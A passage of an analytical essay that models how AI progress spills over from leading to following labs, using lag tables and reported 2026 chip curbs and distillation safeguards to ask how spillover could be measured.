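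Under Gan's assumption that research speed scales with the square root of compute, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute does research at 32% of the leader's speed. If it still keeps pace, spillover must supply the other 68% of its growth. With a six-month lag, that corresponds to a diffusion rate of about 11% a month, close to Gan's 10.6%. The agreement is partly luck, because if research speed scaled with the fourth root of compute, spillover's share would be 44% and the rate about 7%.

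Other parts of the calculation are less reliable than the exponent. The computing power for one training run is a poor measure of a company's research budget, and Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative. In the same table, xAI's Grok 4 used more than 80 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 and scored slightly lower, so developers clearly differ in how well they use their chips. A follower that was simply more efficient would look like one that was learning from the leader. IFP's estimate of how much distillation recovers has the same problem, because it depends on a calculation of how far behind the follower ought to be.

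Better data on the leaders' own research would make spillover easier to estimate. Cunningham and colleagues list three things that AI companies could measure and publish: how fast their algorithms improve, how much their models contribute to research, and how they divide research spending between people, data and computing. With those figures from two laboratories, an economist could estimate how fast each would progress alone and treat the rest of its progress as spillover. The speed at which algorithms improve inside the laboratories is currently among the largest unknowns on the list.

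### A leader that halts

The forms differ most clearly when the leader stops. The table shows the gap, in points, that would remain after the halt, assuming an initial gap of 8 points on Epoch AI's index, a six-month lag and steady growth until then.

| Follower | After 1 month | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal research, no spillover | 6.7 | 4.0 | 0 | follower leads by 4.0 |
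| Copies everything after six months | 6.7 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Proportional catch-up, 80% of growth from spillover | 6.8 | 4.7 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Proportional catch-up, no research of its own | 6.8 | 4.9 | 2.9 | 1.8 |

If the leader paused for a month, the gaps predicted by the spillover forms would differ by a tenth of a point. That is too small to detect, since Epoch AI's 90% interval for the average gap runs from 7 to 11 points. Even after three months, the predictions would differ by less than a point. The pause would have to last about half a year to show whether the follower slows down as it gets close to the leader, and longer to show whether it can continue alone.

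Release delays could also hide when the halt began. A leader that stopped training could keep releasing finished models for months, and the follower could keep learning from them. If only one of several leading companies stopped, the follower could still learn from the others.

### A leader that shuts the follower out

Instead of halting, a leader might continue its research and cut the follower off. If all spillover ended, the follower's calendar lag would grow by s months per month, where s is the share of its progress that had come from spillover. A follower that had got 80% of its progress from the leader would fall another 0.8 months behind each month, while one that had got none would keep its old lag. The early slope of the lag after a complete cut-off would therefore directly measure spillover.

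A partial cut in spillover is harder to interpret because the lag can end up the same under both models. Under proportional catch-up, halving the diffusion rate would lengthen a four-month lag to eight months, where it would stay. Under a fixed delay, safeguards that doubled the time needed to copy would also lengthen it to eight months. To tell the models apart, an observer would have to track the lag as it grew, and the two paths differ by only a month or so in the middle.

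Something like a partial cut in spillover happened in the second half of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI made their models harder to distil. According to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a November Reuters report in The Business Times that relies on unnamed sources, the safeguards were part of the reason Z.ai had not released its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, as planned that month. The report says they had also slowed Moonshot, which had begun to distil models from Google and Meta instead.

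If the sources are right, distillation made a real difference to how fast these two companies could work, but the report gives no way to calculate how much. Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3's performance came from distillation and credits changes to the model's architecture. Moonshot's reported switch to Google and Meta also means that the cut was incomplete, so one American company's safeguards can't show how much a follower depends on American companies as a whole.

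Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the lag could grow from 3–6 months to nine months. It gives no date or method for the estimate. If the lag rose from four months to nine within a year, the followers would be progressing about 40% more slowly than the leaders. Chip restrictions would account for part of that slowdown, so lost spillover could not explain all of it.

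### A follower that loses chips

Cutting a follower's compute slows its own research but may not change what it learns from others. In a hypothetical example, a follower six months behind loses half its compute, which slows its research to 71% of its old speed.

| Follower before the cut | Lag after 12 months | Where the lag ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Equal research, no spillover | 9.5 months | grows without limit |
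| 80% of growth from spillover, copying needs no chips | 6.4 months | 6.4 months |
| 80% of growth from spillover, copying slows with research | 8.1 months | 9.1 months |

If the lag had barely changed after a year, that would be good evidence of spillover that doesn't depend on the follower's chips. A lag of eight or nine months would be ambiguous, because the follower could be doing its own research independently, or it could be copying the leader but need computing power to absorb what it copies.

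In 2025 DeepSeek ran short of suitable chips for its R2 model. It delayed the release after failing to train the model on Huawei's processors, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). eWeek's *DeepSeek’s AI Model Launch Delayed Due to Chip Struggles* adds that Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's offices, but no training run succeeded, and DeepSeek turned to Nvidia hardware. Meanwhile Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 moved up among the leading open-weight models.

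The delay shows that hardware can hold up a follower that has access to everything published. It shows little about the lag between the two sides, because Epoch AI compares the best open-weight model with the best closed one, whoever made them. When one follower falls behind, another takes its place in the data. A two-developer model treats all of these companies as one follower, so testing it requires a shock that hits most of them together.

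The American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 comes closer. It requires licences for overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to twelve or more if it lost all overseas computing. Even if each new model came out no further behind than before, a twelve-month gap between releases would add three months to Moonshot's average lag.

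The chip rule arrived while safeguards against distillation were tightening, so their effects are hard to separate. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the safeguards to affect post-training first, the stage that refines a model for particular tasks, and so to slow intermediate releases. He expects the chip rule to affect the large pretraining runs that build a flagship model's basic capabilities. If he is right, updates to existing models would be better evidence about spillover, and new flagships better evidence about compute.

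The companies also differ in how much they depend on rented chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been adapting their systems to Huawei's chips. If Moonshot and Alibaba fell back during 2027 and the other two did not, compute would be a likelier cause than safeguards against distillation, which all four face. The comparison would be imperfect because Reuters's sources expect the chip rule to delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 as well. Some existing suppliers can also continue without permission until 17 February 2027, so scores from 2026 can't show the rule's full effect.

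### Faster research and single discoveries

When research accelerated steeply in the worked example, the assumption that mattered most was whether copying speeds up too. Lags measured in months could test this, since they would shrink in proportion to the research speedup if copying sped up equally, and stay the same if copying didn't speed up at all.

Measured lags are so far too weak a test of spillover. A speed-up of 50% would shorten a four-month lag only to 2.7 months if copying kept pace, and estimates for GLM-5.2 alone differ by more than that 1.3-month change. Growth in the follower's computing power also shortens lags without any copying, so a shorter lag would be evidence of spillover only after correcting for the follower's chips.

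Dates for individual discoveries could distinguish a fixed delay from proportional catch-up even if progress isn't accelerating. With a fixed delay of six months, every discovery takes about six months to reach the follower. Under proportional catch-up with the same average delay, half arrive within about four months and one in seven takes more than a year. Index lags can't show this spread because a single score combines hundreds of discoveries of different ages.

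DeepSeek's R1 is a well-known example of a single discovery that spread. It came out four months after OpenAI announced o1, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*. That lag is compatible with either form, and also with DeepSeek having started similar work before the announcement. Testing the two forms would require dates for many discoveries, including those that no follower has yet reproduced. A list of famous copies leaves out the slow cases, where the two forms differ most.
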